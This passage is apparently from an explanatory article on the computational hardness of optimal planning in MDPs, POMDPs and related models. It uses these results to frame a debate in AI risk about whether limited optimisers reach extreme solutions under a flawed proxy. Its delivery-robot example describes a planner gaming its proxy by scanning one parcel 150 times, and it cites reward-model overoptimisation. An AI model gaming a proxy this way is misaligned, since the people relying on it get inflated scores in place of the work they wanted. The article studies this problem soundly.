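# The computational hardness of optimal planning and the dangers of limited optimisers

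## Planning problems, proxy goals and the two claims in dispute

In computer science, planning means using a model of an agent's environment to find actions that score well on some measure of success. The agent may be a robot, a chess program or software that books freight. For many large or partly hidden environments, theorists have shown that finding the best plan takes more computing than any machine could supply. They have proved some of these results without unproven assumptions, and the others rest on assumptions that nearly all theorists accept.

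This has become a point of dispute in discussions of AI risk. A familiar worry is that a system maximising a badly chosen goal will arrive at a strange, harmful plan with an enormous score. Some researchers doubt that a real system would get so far, because it cannot search every plan and must settle for one that is good enough. Others think that a strong search is dangerous even if it is imperfect.

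### A delivery robot and its planning problem

A robot delivers parcels in an office building. Each morning, cleaning carts or stacked furniture block some corridors, and the robot cannot see whether a corridor is open until it reaches one end of it. The robot has a floor plan, a list of parcels and a battery that lasts 200 moves. Its task is to deliver as many parcels as possible before the battery runs out.

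This is a planning problem. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, which corridors are open and which parcels remain. An action is anything the robot can do in one step, such as moving to the next junction or handing over a parcel. The horizon is the number of steps that count, here 200. A policy is a rule for choosing an action after each possible history of observations. Unlike a fixed list of moves, it covers contingencies, such as going back to take the lift if the east corridor turns out to be blocked. The best policy is the one with the highest average score over the possible chance events.

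*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) uses a similar robot, which fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. In the example, the robot succeeds in moving 90% of the time and otherwise stays where it is. Five locations, five degrees of tidiness and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is mail waiting, give this small world 400 states. Every further yes-or-no fact doubles the number. For the delivery robot, 20 corridors that may each be open or blocked give 1,048,576 patterns, not counting positions or parcels. Such growth made many AI researchers doubt that methods that list every state could ever handle problems of a reasonable size.

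A planning problem also includes a criterion for success, which need not be to maximise anything. Boutilier and colleagues mention the alternative of requiring the robot to reach its goal with sufficient probability while avoiding disastrous states with near certainty.

Now suppose that every corridor has a camera and the robot receives a live map. Chance still plays a part, because the wheels may slip, but the robot always sees the current state. A planning problem of this kind is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Its model gives, for each state $s$ and action $a$, the probability of each possible next state, together with a reward. The name comes from the Markov assumption, by which the present state holds everything in the past that matters for predicting the future:

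$$\Pr(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t-1},a_{t-1},\dots,s_0)=\Pr(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

An agent in an MDP can therefore ignore how it reached its current state. It can act optimally by following a table that gives one action for each combination of state and number of remaining steps.

Without the cameras, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent gets only incomplete or noisy observations of the state. The table no longer suffices. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) explain in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that the best action may now depend on the whole history of actions and observations. The robot may have the same view at a junction on two different mornings but need to turn left on one and right on the other, because on one of them it found the northern corridor blocked ten minutes earlier. The best plan may even include a detour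 just to gather information.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the robot has four possible moves at each step and then observes whether the way ahead is open, 20 steps allow up to $8^{20}$ histories, or about $10^{18}$, and the battery still has 180 moves left. An optimal policy may therefore be too long to write down, even if it could be found.

### How computer scientists grade difficulty

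Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory their most efficient algorithms need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that the field usually studies decision problems, which have a yes-or-no answer. Adding a threshold turns a planning problem into a decision problem, such as whether there is a policy that delivers at least 12 parcels on average. Theorists express an algorithm's running time as a function of the size $n$ of its input, which here is the length of the description of the building and the parcels. They use the worst-case running time, which is the largest number of steps the algorithm takes on any input of that size.

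The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ steps. Complexity theorists treat these problems as feasible, and call a problem intractable if no algorithm solves all its instances in polynomial time. Exponential growth is much faster, even for small inputs. At $n=60$, $n^2$ is 3,600, while $2^n$ is about $10^{18}$.

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list of 300 names is easy, but no known method finds such a list significantly faster than trying all the groups. The delivery robot faces an NP problem even when all the corridors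 are open and nothing happens by chance. Deciding whether any round trip through a given set of rooms fits within the battery's range is the travelling salesman problem.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Many typical PSPACE problems have the form of a game, where the task is to decide whether a player has a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on to a win. Planning under uncertainty has much the same form, with the environment's responses as the replies. EXP is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, including deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an $n \times n$ board. Undecidable problems lie outside all these classes, because no algorithm gives the right answer to them on every input, even with unlimited time and memory. The best-known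 example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop.

Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems using a reduction, which is a fast translation that turns every instance of problem X into an instance of problem Y with the same answer. A fast algorithm for Y then gives a fast algorithm for X, so Y is at least as difficult as X. A problem is "hard" for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and "complete" for the class if it is also a member. The direction of a reduction is easy to get wrong. To prove the robot's problem NP-hard, a theorist starts from an NP-complete problem, such as whether a logical formula can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables. The theorist then shows how to turn any formula into a building in which the robot can finish its round exactly when such an assignment exists.

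The classes form a chain, each containing the one before:

$$\mathrm{P}\subseteq\mathrm{NP}\subseteq\mathrm{PSPACE}\subseteq\mathrm{EXP}$$

Mathematicians have proved that some problems in EXP are not in P, so at least one of the three steps from P to EXP must be a real increase, but which one is unknown. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP or from PSPACE, though both beliefs are very widely held. A proof that a planning problem is EXP-hard therefore shows, without further assumptions, that it is intractable, whereas a proof that it is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard (as planning in POMDPs with a fixed horizon is) shows this only if P differs from NP or PSPACE respectively.

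Results obtained with AI in the autumn of 2026 settled related conjectures but left these questions open. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, which holds that the satisfiability problem for simple logical formulas requires fully exponential time. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the new algorithm runs in roughly $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ time, which is less than exponential but still grows faster than every polynomial. It brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem. A month later Anthropic proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but according to *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the proof provides no technique for separating P and NP themselves.

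All of these statements concern worst cases. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, but those instances may never arise in practice. For example, the buildings produced by a reduction from logical formulas need not resemble any real office. Fortnow argues more generally in Computational Complexity that existing solvers could work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP, and that a proof of P = NP could rest on an algorithm too slow to use.

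### The true objective and the proxy

So far the robot's score has been the number of parcels delivered. In practice, the designers' true objective is harder to write down. They want each parcel to reach the right person, undamaged and on time, without the robot hitting anyone in the corridor. The software can instead count, for example, how many times the robot scans a parcel at an office door. This count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in that designers train or tell an agent to maximise.

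A proxy usually tracks its goal, but trouble may start when something optimises the proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) formalise this idea by giving each state $s$ a true value $G(s)$ and a proxy value $M(s)$. They imagine a regulator who cannot act on $G$ directly and so admits only the states in which $M(s)$ reaches some threshold $c$. A Goodhart effect occurs when such optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between proxy and goal. They distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect.

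In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the true goal. Height helps in basketball, for example, but Scott Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6′3″.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8′11″ and needed leg braces to walk.

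In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes to raise the proxy in a way that does not also raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from language models. If long answers tend to be good only because informative answers are long, selecting for length produces longer answers of no higher quality.

In adversarial Goodhart, the behaviour of a second agent with its own goals breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. In a story about colonial India that may well be apocryphal, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras to collect it.

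These differ considerably in how much harm they do. When the only problem is regressional, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet, according to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, though it will fall short of expectations. Extremal effects can make the outcome worse as the proxy rises, and they are the most relevant to the dispute about limited planners. Demski and Garrabrant write in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, but optimising too hard leads out of the typical range.

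Suppose that ordinary policies earn the robot about 12 scans a day. A policy of standing at the nearest door and scanning one parcel 150 times scores far higher on the proxy but delivers only one parcel. A plan like this, which scores far above ordinary plans on the proxy and differs greatly from ordinary behaviour, is an extreme solution. Extreme solutions need not be harmful; a brilliant new route through the building might count as one. The fear is that many of them will be harmful when the proxy is flawed.

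### The two claims

The dispute is over what to expect from a limited planner, an agent that searches for high-scoring plans with finite time, memory and information, as every real agent does.

One claim is that limited planners rarely reach extreme solutions. Its defenders argue that the best plan in a rich environment is too hard to compute, so a real agent has to settle for one that is good enough (economists call this satisficing), and that most such plans are close to ordinary behaviour. They conclude that we can learn little about the machines people can build from arguments about what a perfect maximiser would do.

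The opposing claim is that approximate optimisation stays dangerous when the search is powerful. Its proponents can accept every theorem about hardness, because they think a plan can cause harm without being optimal. The plan only has to raise the proxy to a level where it no longer tracks the true objective, and a great many plans may do that. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, and they single out AI for that reason.

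Both sides can therefore agree that no machine will find the optimum. They disagree about how far from ordinary behaviour a feasible search can get, and how far it must get before the proxy fails.

People on both sides often confuse how capable a limited agent can be with what sort of plan it picks. Capability is how well the agent scores compared with a human or a rival program. A robot that never finds the best route may still outperform every human courier in the building, even though perfect planning is hard. The sort of plan concerns how the agent gets its score. A feeble planner might accidentally find the trick of scanning one parcel over and over, because finding it takes very little search. A much stronger planner that only considers small changes to the couriers' usual routes might never find it. So falling short of the optimum is weak evidence that an agent's plans are ordinary,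 and great capability does not by itself show that they are strange.

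## How hard it is to find an optimal plan

Those who expect limited planners to stay near ordinary behaviour start from theorems about the difficulty of optimal planning. That difficulty depends on what the agent can see and, less obviously, on how the designers write the problem down. Theorists measure running time against the length of the input, so a method that counts as fast when the input lists every state of a building can count as extremely slow when the input is a one-page description of the same building.

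### When the input lists every state

Suppose that the delivery robot has its live map, and that its designers can afford a table of every state and, for each action, the probability of each next state. They want to know whether any policy earns at least a certain average reward in a certain number of steps. Backward induction settles this by starting from the end. With one step left, the value of a state is the highest reward that any action earns there. With two steps left, the algorithm adds each action's immediate reward to the average value of the states it may lead to, and keeps the highest total. It carries on like this back to the first step:

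$$V_k(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s')\Big]$$

Here $V_k(s)$ is the best average total reward from state $s$ with $k$ steps left, and $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward. For the 400-state robot of Boutilier and colleagues, planning 200 steps ahead with four actions takes about 128 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in less than a second.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that MDPs in this form are complete for P. They are therefore tractable, but they are among the hardest problems in P, and using many processors probably cannot speed them up greatly. Even tractable problems can be slow to solve, and Littman, Dean and Kaelbling argued in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (1995) that researchers still needed practical algorithms for solving large MDPs quickly.

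### When the input describes states by their features

The main obstacle is the size of the table. Fifty true-or-false features give $2^{50}$ states, or about $10^{15}$. A computer that handled a billion states a second would need 13 days to visit each state once, and with sixty features it would need 36 years. Designers therefore describe the features instead of listing every state. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. For example, the robot can unlock the storeroom only if it is at the door with the key, and afterwards the door is unlocked.

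Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied the simplest version of planning, with no chance events and nothing hidden. Given an initial state, a set of actions and a goal, the task is only to decide whether any sequence of actions, however long, reaches the goal. Bylander proved that this is PSPACE-complete, even when no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions.

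Finding an optimal plan is hard partly because a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. For example, a panel might have 50 switches, all off. A switch turns on only if every switch to its right is already on, and turning it on resets those switches to off. The only way to get all 50 on is to count upwards in binary, which takes $2^{50}-1$ moves, or about 36 million years at one move a second.

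A program can nevertheless check for such plans with little memory. To find out whether $2^{50}$ steps are enough to get from state A to state B, it tries every possible midpoint C and checks whether $2^{49}$ steps are enough for each half. It splits each half in the same way until only single steps remain. The running time is immense, but the program stores only about 50 midpoints of 50 bits each at any moment, which puts the problem in PSPACE.

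Bylander showed that the problem is also PSPACE-hard by encoding computations as planning problems. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape. Features can record the symbol in each square and the machine's position, and each step the machine can take at each square becomes an action. A plan that reaches the goal then exists exactly when the machine's computation ends in "yes". A fast planning algorithm could therefore predict the outcome of any computation that fits in a polynomial amount of memory.

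Theorists still don't know exactly how hard some restricted forms of planning are. Bylander showed that planning is NP-hard even when each action has only one precondition and one postcondition. Three decades later, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues were still studying how hard that case is in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (2026).

Bylander also concluded that a theory of intelligence that relies on intractable computation must be wrong, because "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations", and presumably robots don't either. The paper allows for methods that solve most instances efficiently, when partial or approximate solutions are acceptable. Much of the later dispute about limited planners is over how much that exception covers.

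### Adding chance

Actions may also have uncertain outcomes. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) gives a small example with two features, whether a beach has a moat and whether it has a sandcastle. Digging produces a moat half the time. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. With time for only two actions, digging first gives a 37.5% chance of a castle, while trying to build the castle twice gives 43.75%. With fifty features, there would be too many possibilities to compare by hand.

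In *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, Littman (1997) proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal with sufficient probability is EXP-complete when the input describes states by their features. If the plan may take only a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The agent always sees the full state, so the difficulty doesn't come from hidden information.

A construction in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) shows where the difficulty does come from. It starts from a logical circuit, a network of gates that computes a single 0 or 1 from fixed inputs. The agent begins at the output gate and walks backwards towards the inputs. At an OR gate it chooses which of two wires to follow, and at an AND gate a coin toss chooses. It earns a reward if it ends at an input of 1. An agent that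 can be sure of the reward must therefore be walking through a circuit whose output is 1, and the reverse also holds. (NOT gates need some extra bookkeeping.)

If the input lists the circuit gate by gate, computing its output is easy, and so is solving the MDP. But a description with a few dozen features can define a circuit with $10^{15}$ gates, and evaluating circuits described this compactly is EXP-complete. Planning problems of this kind are therefore intractable whether or not P = NP.

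### Hidden states

Without the cameras, the robot must choose its actions from what it has observed so far. The input again lists every state, and the robot has a fixed number of steps, no larger than the number of states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether some policy reaches a given average reward is PSPACE-complete in this case.

The number of possible policies grows at an extraordinary rate. Take the smallest interesting case, with two actions and two possible observations. The policy must specify a first action, an action for each of the two observations that may follow, an action for each of the four possible pairs of observations, and so on. At horizon $H$ this makes $2^H-1$ separate choices between two actions:

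$$\text{number of deterministic policies}=2^{\,2^H-1}$$

At horizon 5 there are $2^{31}$ policies, or about two billion, and a computer could try them all. At horizon 10 there are $2^{1023}$, or about $10^{308}$. At horizon 20 the number of policies has more than 315,000 digits.

A problem can have this many possible plans and still be easy to solve. A 400-state MDP with four actions has more than $10^{240}$ possible tables for a single time step, but backward induction finds the best one quickly because it can settle each state separately. In a POMDP, it would have to work with belief states, which give the probability of each true state after everything the agent has seen. Different histories can lead to different beliefs, so the number of cases may still grow exponentially. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a belief state "summarises without shrinking" the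 space of histories.

A cleverer algorithm might still avoid this work. Theorists need a reduction to argue that no such algorithm exists, and the simplest one uses a robot that sees nothing.

### A reduction from logic to blind planning

The reduction starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. An instance is a formula made up of clauses, each of which offers three ways of being true. Lusena and colleagues use this example:

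$$(\lnot x_1\lor x_3\lor x_4)\land(x_1\lor\lnot x_2\lor x_4)$$

The first clause is true if $x_1$ is false or if $x_3$ or $x_4$ is true, and the second works similarly. The question is whether the four variables can be set to true or false so that both clauses are true.

The theorist now designs a building with one corridor for each clause. The robot starts in a random corridor and cannot tell which one it is in. For each variable in turn, it presses 1 for true or 0 for false. If its choice for $x_1$ makes its corridor's clause true, the robot moves onto a safe track that leads to the exit whatever it presses afterwards. Otherwise it continues down the corridor to the choice for $x_2$. If it reaches the end of the corridor without making the clause true, it falls into a pit.

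Because the robot sees nothing, its policy is a list of four choices, which are the same in both corridors. Each policy corresponds to one assignment. The list 0, 0, 0, 1 gets the robot out of both corridors. The list 1, 0, 0, 0 works in the second corridor but fails in the first, so it succeeds half the time. A policy that is certain to reach the exit exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

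The building is also small, so the translation is fast. For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, it has $nm+n+3$ states, or 15 in the example. A formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses gives about 43,000 states but $2^{100}$ possible policies. An algorithm that solved every blind planning problem in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

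Observations make the problem harder still, at least in the worst case. The formula becomes a game in which the agent sets some variables and coin tosses set the others. The agent can see the results of earlier tosses, so its policy must specify a response to every possible sequence. Deciding whether the agent has a strategy that makes the formula true more than half the time is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial memory by examining one sequence at a time and keeping a running total.

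Planning with a hidden state is PSPACE-complete here, while planning with full sight was EXP-complete. This is because the input here lists every state, whereas the earlier input only described features. Rintanen (2004) proved in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* that when the input describes features and the state is also partly hidden, deciding whether any plan is certain to succeed is complete for doubly exponential time, which grows like $2^{2^n}$.

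### Several agents with separate observations

Suppose two robots share the deliveries and cannot communicate while they work. Each has only its own observations, and the designers want a pair of policies that does well for the team. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that deciding whether good enough policies exist is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, even though the input lists every state and the horizon is shorter than that list. NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP. A "yes" answer to a problem in NEXP has a proof of at most exponential length, in this case the policies, which an algorithm can check in exponential time.

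The proof of hardness uses a tiling puzzle. The input gives the side length of a square board, some types of tile, and rules for which types may lie next to each other. The task is to decide whether the whole board can be tiled legally. Since the side length is written in binary, 20 bits are enough to specify a board with a trillion squares.

An earlier version of the proof, by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), turns this puzzle into a planning problem. The environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a type of tile for its square. The environment keeps track only of how the squares are related, such as whether they are the same or adjacent, and imposes a penalty if the two answers break a rule. Neither agent knows which square the other has seen, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both answer from the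 same legal tiling of the entire board. For the trillion-square board, revealing the squares takes just 80 steps.

This problem is provably intractable, because P and NEXP are known to differ. If EXP and NEXP also differ, as theorists believe, the worst cases take more than exponential time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* traces the extra difficulty to the lack of a common belief state. A channel that made all observations public would turn the problem back into an ordinary POMDP. Some restricted versions are much easier, and Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* identifies classes whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P.

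### No time limit

A robot that can recharge its battery may work indefinitely. Its designers might then care about its long-run average reward per step, or they might discount future rewards, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\beta^t$ for some $\beta$ below 1. When states are hidden, no algorithm can always decide correctly whether some policy exceeds a given score under either criterion. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in 1999, as Lusena and colleagues recount.

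The proof turns any computer program into a planning problem for a blind agent. If the program halts, exactly one policy scores nearly 1 and all the others score nearly 0. If it never halts, every policy scores nearly 0. An algorithm that could tell a high best score from a low one would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Lusena and colleagues point out that even a rough estimate of the best long-run average would be enough to solve it, so no algorithm can provide one in general.

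Discounting makes this result much less severe. With $\beta=0.9$, the steps after the first hundred carry less than 0.003% of the total weight. An algorithm can therefore ignore the distant future and, given enough time, still come as close to the optimum as its designers like. However, it cannot always decide whether the best score is just above or just below a threshold.

### Which results rest on unproved assumptions

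The theorems differ in how firmly they establish intractability. The table shows how hard each problem is and what theorists must assume to conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm solves all its instances.

| Planning problem | Input | Difficulty | Assumption needed for intractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | Lists states | P-complete | Tractable |
| Blind planning, fixed horizon | Lists states | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
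| POMDP, fixed horizon | Lists states | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Planning without chance or hidden states | Describes features | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Planning with chance but no hidden states | Describes features | EXP-complete | None |
| Two or more agents, separate observations, fixed horizon | Lists states | NEXP-complete | None |
| POMDP without a time limit | Lists states | Undecidable | None |

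P ≠ PSPACE is the safer assumption of the two, because it follows from P ≠ NP and might hold even if P = NP. None of these results depends on the exponential time hypothesis, so OpenAI's refutation of it in October 2026 does not affect them.

### Guarantees of a nearly optimal plan

A designer who cannot find the best plan may accept one that scores at least half as well. Theorists call a polynomial-time algorithm an $\varepsilon$-approximation if, on every instance, its policy earns at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of what the best policy earns. This guarantees at least half the best score when $\varepsilon=0.5$ and at least a hundredth when $\varepsilon=0.99$. Such algorithms exist for many hard problems, but Lusena and colleagues showed that they probably do not exist for POMDPs, however close $\varepsilon$ is to 1.

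Their argument for blind planning extends the building with corridors. If no assignment satisfies a formula with $m$ clauses, every policy fails in at least one corridor, and so reaches the exit with probability at most $1-1/m$. For a large formula this is barely below 1, and an approximate planner might not notice the difference. Lusena and colleagues therefore join $m^2$ copies of the building end to end, so that the exit of each leads into the next, and place a single reward after the last. If the formula is satisfiable, the robot can repeat a satisfying assignment in every copy and collect the reward for certain. If not, its chance of getting through is at most

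$$\left(1-\frac1m\right)^{m^2}\le e^{-m}$$

With ten clauses, the robot's chance is below 0.00003. Suppose a fast algorithm always achieved at least a thousandth of the best possible score. It would score at least 0.001 if the formula were satisfiable and less than 0.00003 if it were not, so we could tell from the score whether the formula was satisfiable. The same reasoning works for any fixed fraction if the formula is large enough. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore guarantee a fixed fraction of the best score only if P = NP.

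Finding a good policy is hard even among memoryless policies, which respond only to the current observation. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a memoryless policy at least as good as the average of all such policies. The proof uses instances in which a policy scores 1 if it encodes a satisfying assignment of a formula and 0 otherwise, so when the formula is satisfiable, any policy that matches the average must encode a satisfying assignment.

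Lusena and colleagues proved that, for policies that may use the whole history, even approximating the best score without producing a policy is possible in polynomial time only if P = PSPACE. The proof uses the game between an agent and coin tosses. A 1992 theorem by Adi Shamir lets them choose formulas for which the agent either has a strategy that nearly always wins or has only strategies that nearly always lose. The agent and the coin tosses first set the values of all the variables. Then the process goes through the formula clause by clause, and the agent must repeat the values.

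An agent could cheat by changing its answers halfway. The process cannot store every value, since that would take exponentially many states, so it stores one at random, hidden from the agent, and excludes the agent from all later rounds if a later answer contradicts it. With enough rounds, cheating is no longer worthwhile, and there is a gap between the best achievable scores for winning and losing formulas.

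These statements concern fractions of the best score, and results about absolute error need more care. Golowich and colleagues note that if total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the 1987 theorem only shows that getting within an exponentially small distance of the optimum is hard. Later proofs showed that getting within a constant distance is also hard. For MDPs described by features, Lusena and colleagues proved without any assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm always comes within a fixed amount of the best score. That theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the rewards in the proof are too large to write out in full and the fixed amount is tiny by comparison.

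### Plans too long to write down

Even an agent with unlimited time to plan in advance would have to store the result. A POMDP policy stored as a plain table needs an entry for every possible history. With two possible observations at each step, the table has 1,023 entries at horizon 10 and about $10^{15}$ at horizon 50.

A program may be able to compress a table that has patterns, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this cannot always shorten it enough. If every optimal policy had a description of polynomial length, PSPACE would equal a much smaller class, which contains problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" with one round of choice and reply.

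Golowich and colleagues extended this to nearly optimal policies and to longer descriptions. A description here is any stored data from which a fast program can compute the next action, given the history so far. It can be quasipolynomially long, for example $2^{(\log n)^2}$, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. They proved that if a nearly optimal policy with such a description always existed, the exponential hierarchy, a sequence of ever larger complexity classes built on exponential time, would collapse to its second level, which few theorists expect.

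Their proof relies on policies being easy to test. Someone could support a claim that a POMDP has a high best score by giving the policy's description, and a sceptic could simulate the policy many times and average the rewards. Every problem in PSPACE would then have a fairly short proof that a randomised algorithm could check, which implies the collapse.

The result also covers agents that never write a policy down. A robot might keep only its model of the building and compute each move when it needs it. If a fast program could always do this nearly optimally, the model would count as a short description of a nearly optimal policy. So, unless the collapse occurs, there are some POMDPs for which no fast program of this kind can choose moves nearly optimally, even one with a large store of advice prepared for that particular building.

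Designers can consider only policies short enough to store, but finding the best of these is still hard. Mundhenk (2000) proved in *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* that this problem is $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete for POMDPs with a fixed horizon. The class $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$ lies between NP and PSPACE. An algorithm for such a problem can guess a policy, as in NP, but must then work out how well the policy does on average over all the chance events. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk found that when the input describes features, this evaluation is hard even for a fixed list of actions, because the number of possible outcomes may be exponential.

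## What the hardness theorems do not rule out

The theorems on optimal planning concern algorithms that must handle every instance of a problem, whereas the delivery robot has to cope with only one building. Its designers may also accept a plan a few per cent worse than the best, let the robot run simulations, or put a camera in a corridor that keeps causing trouble. Each of these takes the problem outside the theorems' scope, but some help much more than others.

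### Ordinary instances

Bylander proved that planning is PSPACE-complete even without chance events or hidden states, yet existing programs solve some enormous instances. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, cites a satellite problem from a planning competition that Jussi Rintanen's planner solved in 2012. The planner translated the problem, which had 989,250 possible actions, into a logical formula with about 20 million variables, so the number of possible assignments has about six million digits. Not counting the translation, it found a plan in 14.5 seconds without backtracking (undoing an earlier choice). A hard formula of that size would have required an astronomical number of failed guesses.

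Researchers have likewise found the shortest round trip through 85,900 cities, although the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard.

Ordinary instances are not always easy, though. Cryptography depends on problems that seem to be hard on almost every randomly chosen instance, such as factoring the product of two large primes. No theorem establishes which kind of instance an AI system will mostly face. Lance Fortnow suspects that few hard instances matter outside cryptography. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he asks what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that other methods do not already allow.

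### Approximate answers

Some hard problems have fast algorithms that always come close to the best answer. If a direct route is never longer than a detour, an algorithm from 1976 finds a round trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. According to Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), some researchers tried to prove that no fast algorithm could guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP. In 2020 a team disproved this with an algorithm that lowers the factor by $1/10^{36}$.

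POMDPs probably have no such algorithm for any fixed fraction of the best score, and other problems have sharp limits. Suppose the designers want to put cameras at as few junctions as possible, with a camera at one or both ends of every corridor. A simple method is to pick any corridor with no camera at either end, put cameras at both ends, and repeat. Any working arrangement needs at least one camera from each of these pairs, so this method never uses more than twice the minimum. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed factor below two unless P = NP. That limit follows from the unique games conjecture. *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026.

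These guarantees also cover the worst cases, and programs often do much better on real data. Gwern mentions a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length by 2007.

### Sampling the future

Random sampling helps when a problem is hard because it involves adding up a vast number of possibilities. Calculating exactly how well a fixed plan does is hard in the worst case, but the designers can run the plan in a simulator. About 10,000 runs are enough to estimate its success rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, however many outcomes are possible. Similarly, the sample size an opinion poll needs hardly depends on the size of the country.

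Kearns, Mansour and Ng built a planning method on this idea in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (2002). It applies when the agent sees the current state and has a simulator of its environment. To choose a move, the robot simulates each of its $k$ possible actions $C$ times. From every state that it reaches in this way, it again simulates every action $C$ times, and so on to a depth of $H$ steps. It then works backwards through the resulting tree, averaging over the samples and keeping the best action at each state. The number of simulated steps is roughly

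$$(kC)^H$$

The number of states does not appear in this formula. Kearns, Mansour and Ng proved that the robot's choices are nearly optimal if $C$ and $H$ are large enough. How large they must be depends on the desired accuracy, the number of actions, the range of rewards and the discount factor.

This is consistent with the theorem that planning in an MDP described by features is EXP-complete, because the instances behind that theorem need extremely long plans, whereas sparse sampling relies on discounting to ignore the distant future. The computation sparse sampling needs also grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. With four actions and ten samples of each, looking five steps ahead takes about 100 million simulated steps, and looking ten steps ahead takes about $10^{16}$. With a discount factor of 0.9, looking 22 steps ahead takes more than $10^{35}$ simulated steps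 and still ignores about a tenth of the total discount weight.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng also showed that a planner with only a simulator needs, in the worst case, a number of simulator calls that grows exponentially with the horizon $H$. If the only reward lies at the end of one of $2^H$ paths, the planner may have to try most of them. Programs for chess and Go look further ahead by spending most of their simulations on moves that a neural network rates highly, but they lose the guarantee of near-optimal choices.

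A huge environment therefore does not hinder a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. The robot could discover by looking two steps ahead that scanning the same parcel twice counts as two scans, no matter how many rooms the building has.

### When observations are informative

Sparse sampling assumes that the robot sees the state. Golowich and colleagues looked for a natural condition that makes planning easier when the robot cannot see it. In the simplest hardness proof the agent sees nothing, so they asked what happens if every observation carries at least some information.

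Let $b$ and $b'$ be two belief states, and let $\mathbb{O}^\top b$ be the distribution of observations that $b$ leads to. An environment is $\gamma$-observable if at every step, for every pair of beliefs,

$$\|\mathbb{O}^\top b-\mathbb{O}^\top b'\|_1\ \ge\ \gamma\,\|b-b'\|_1$$

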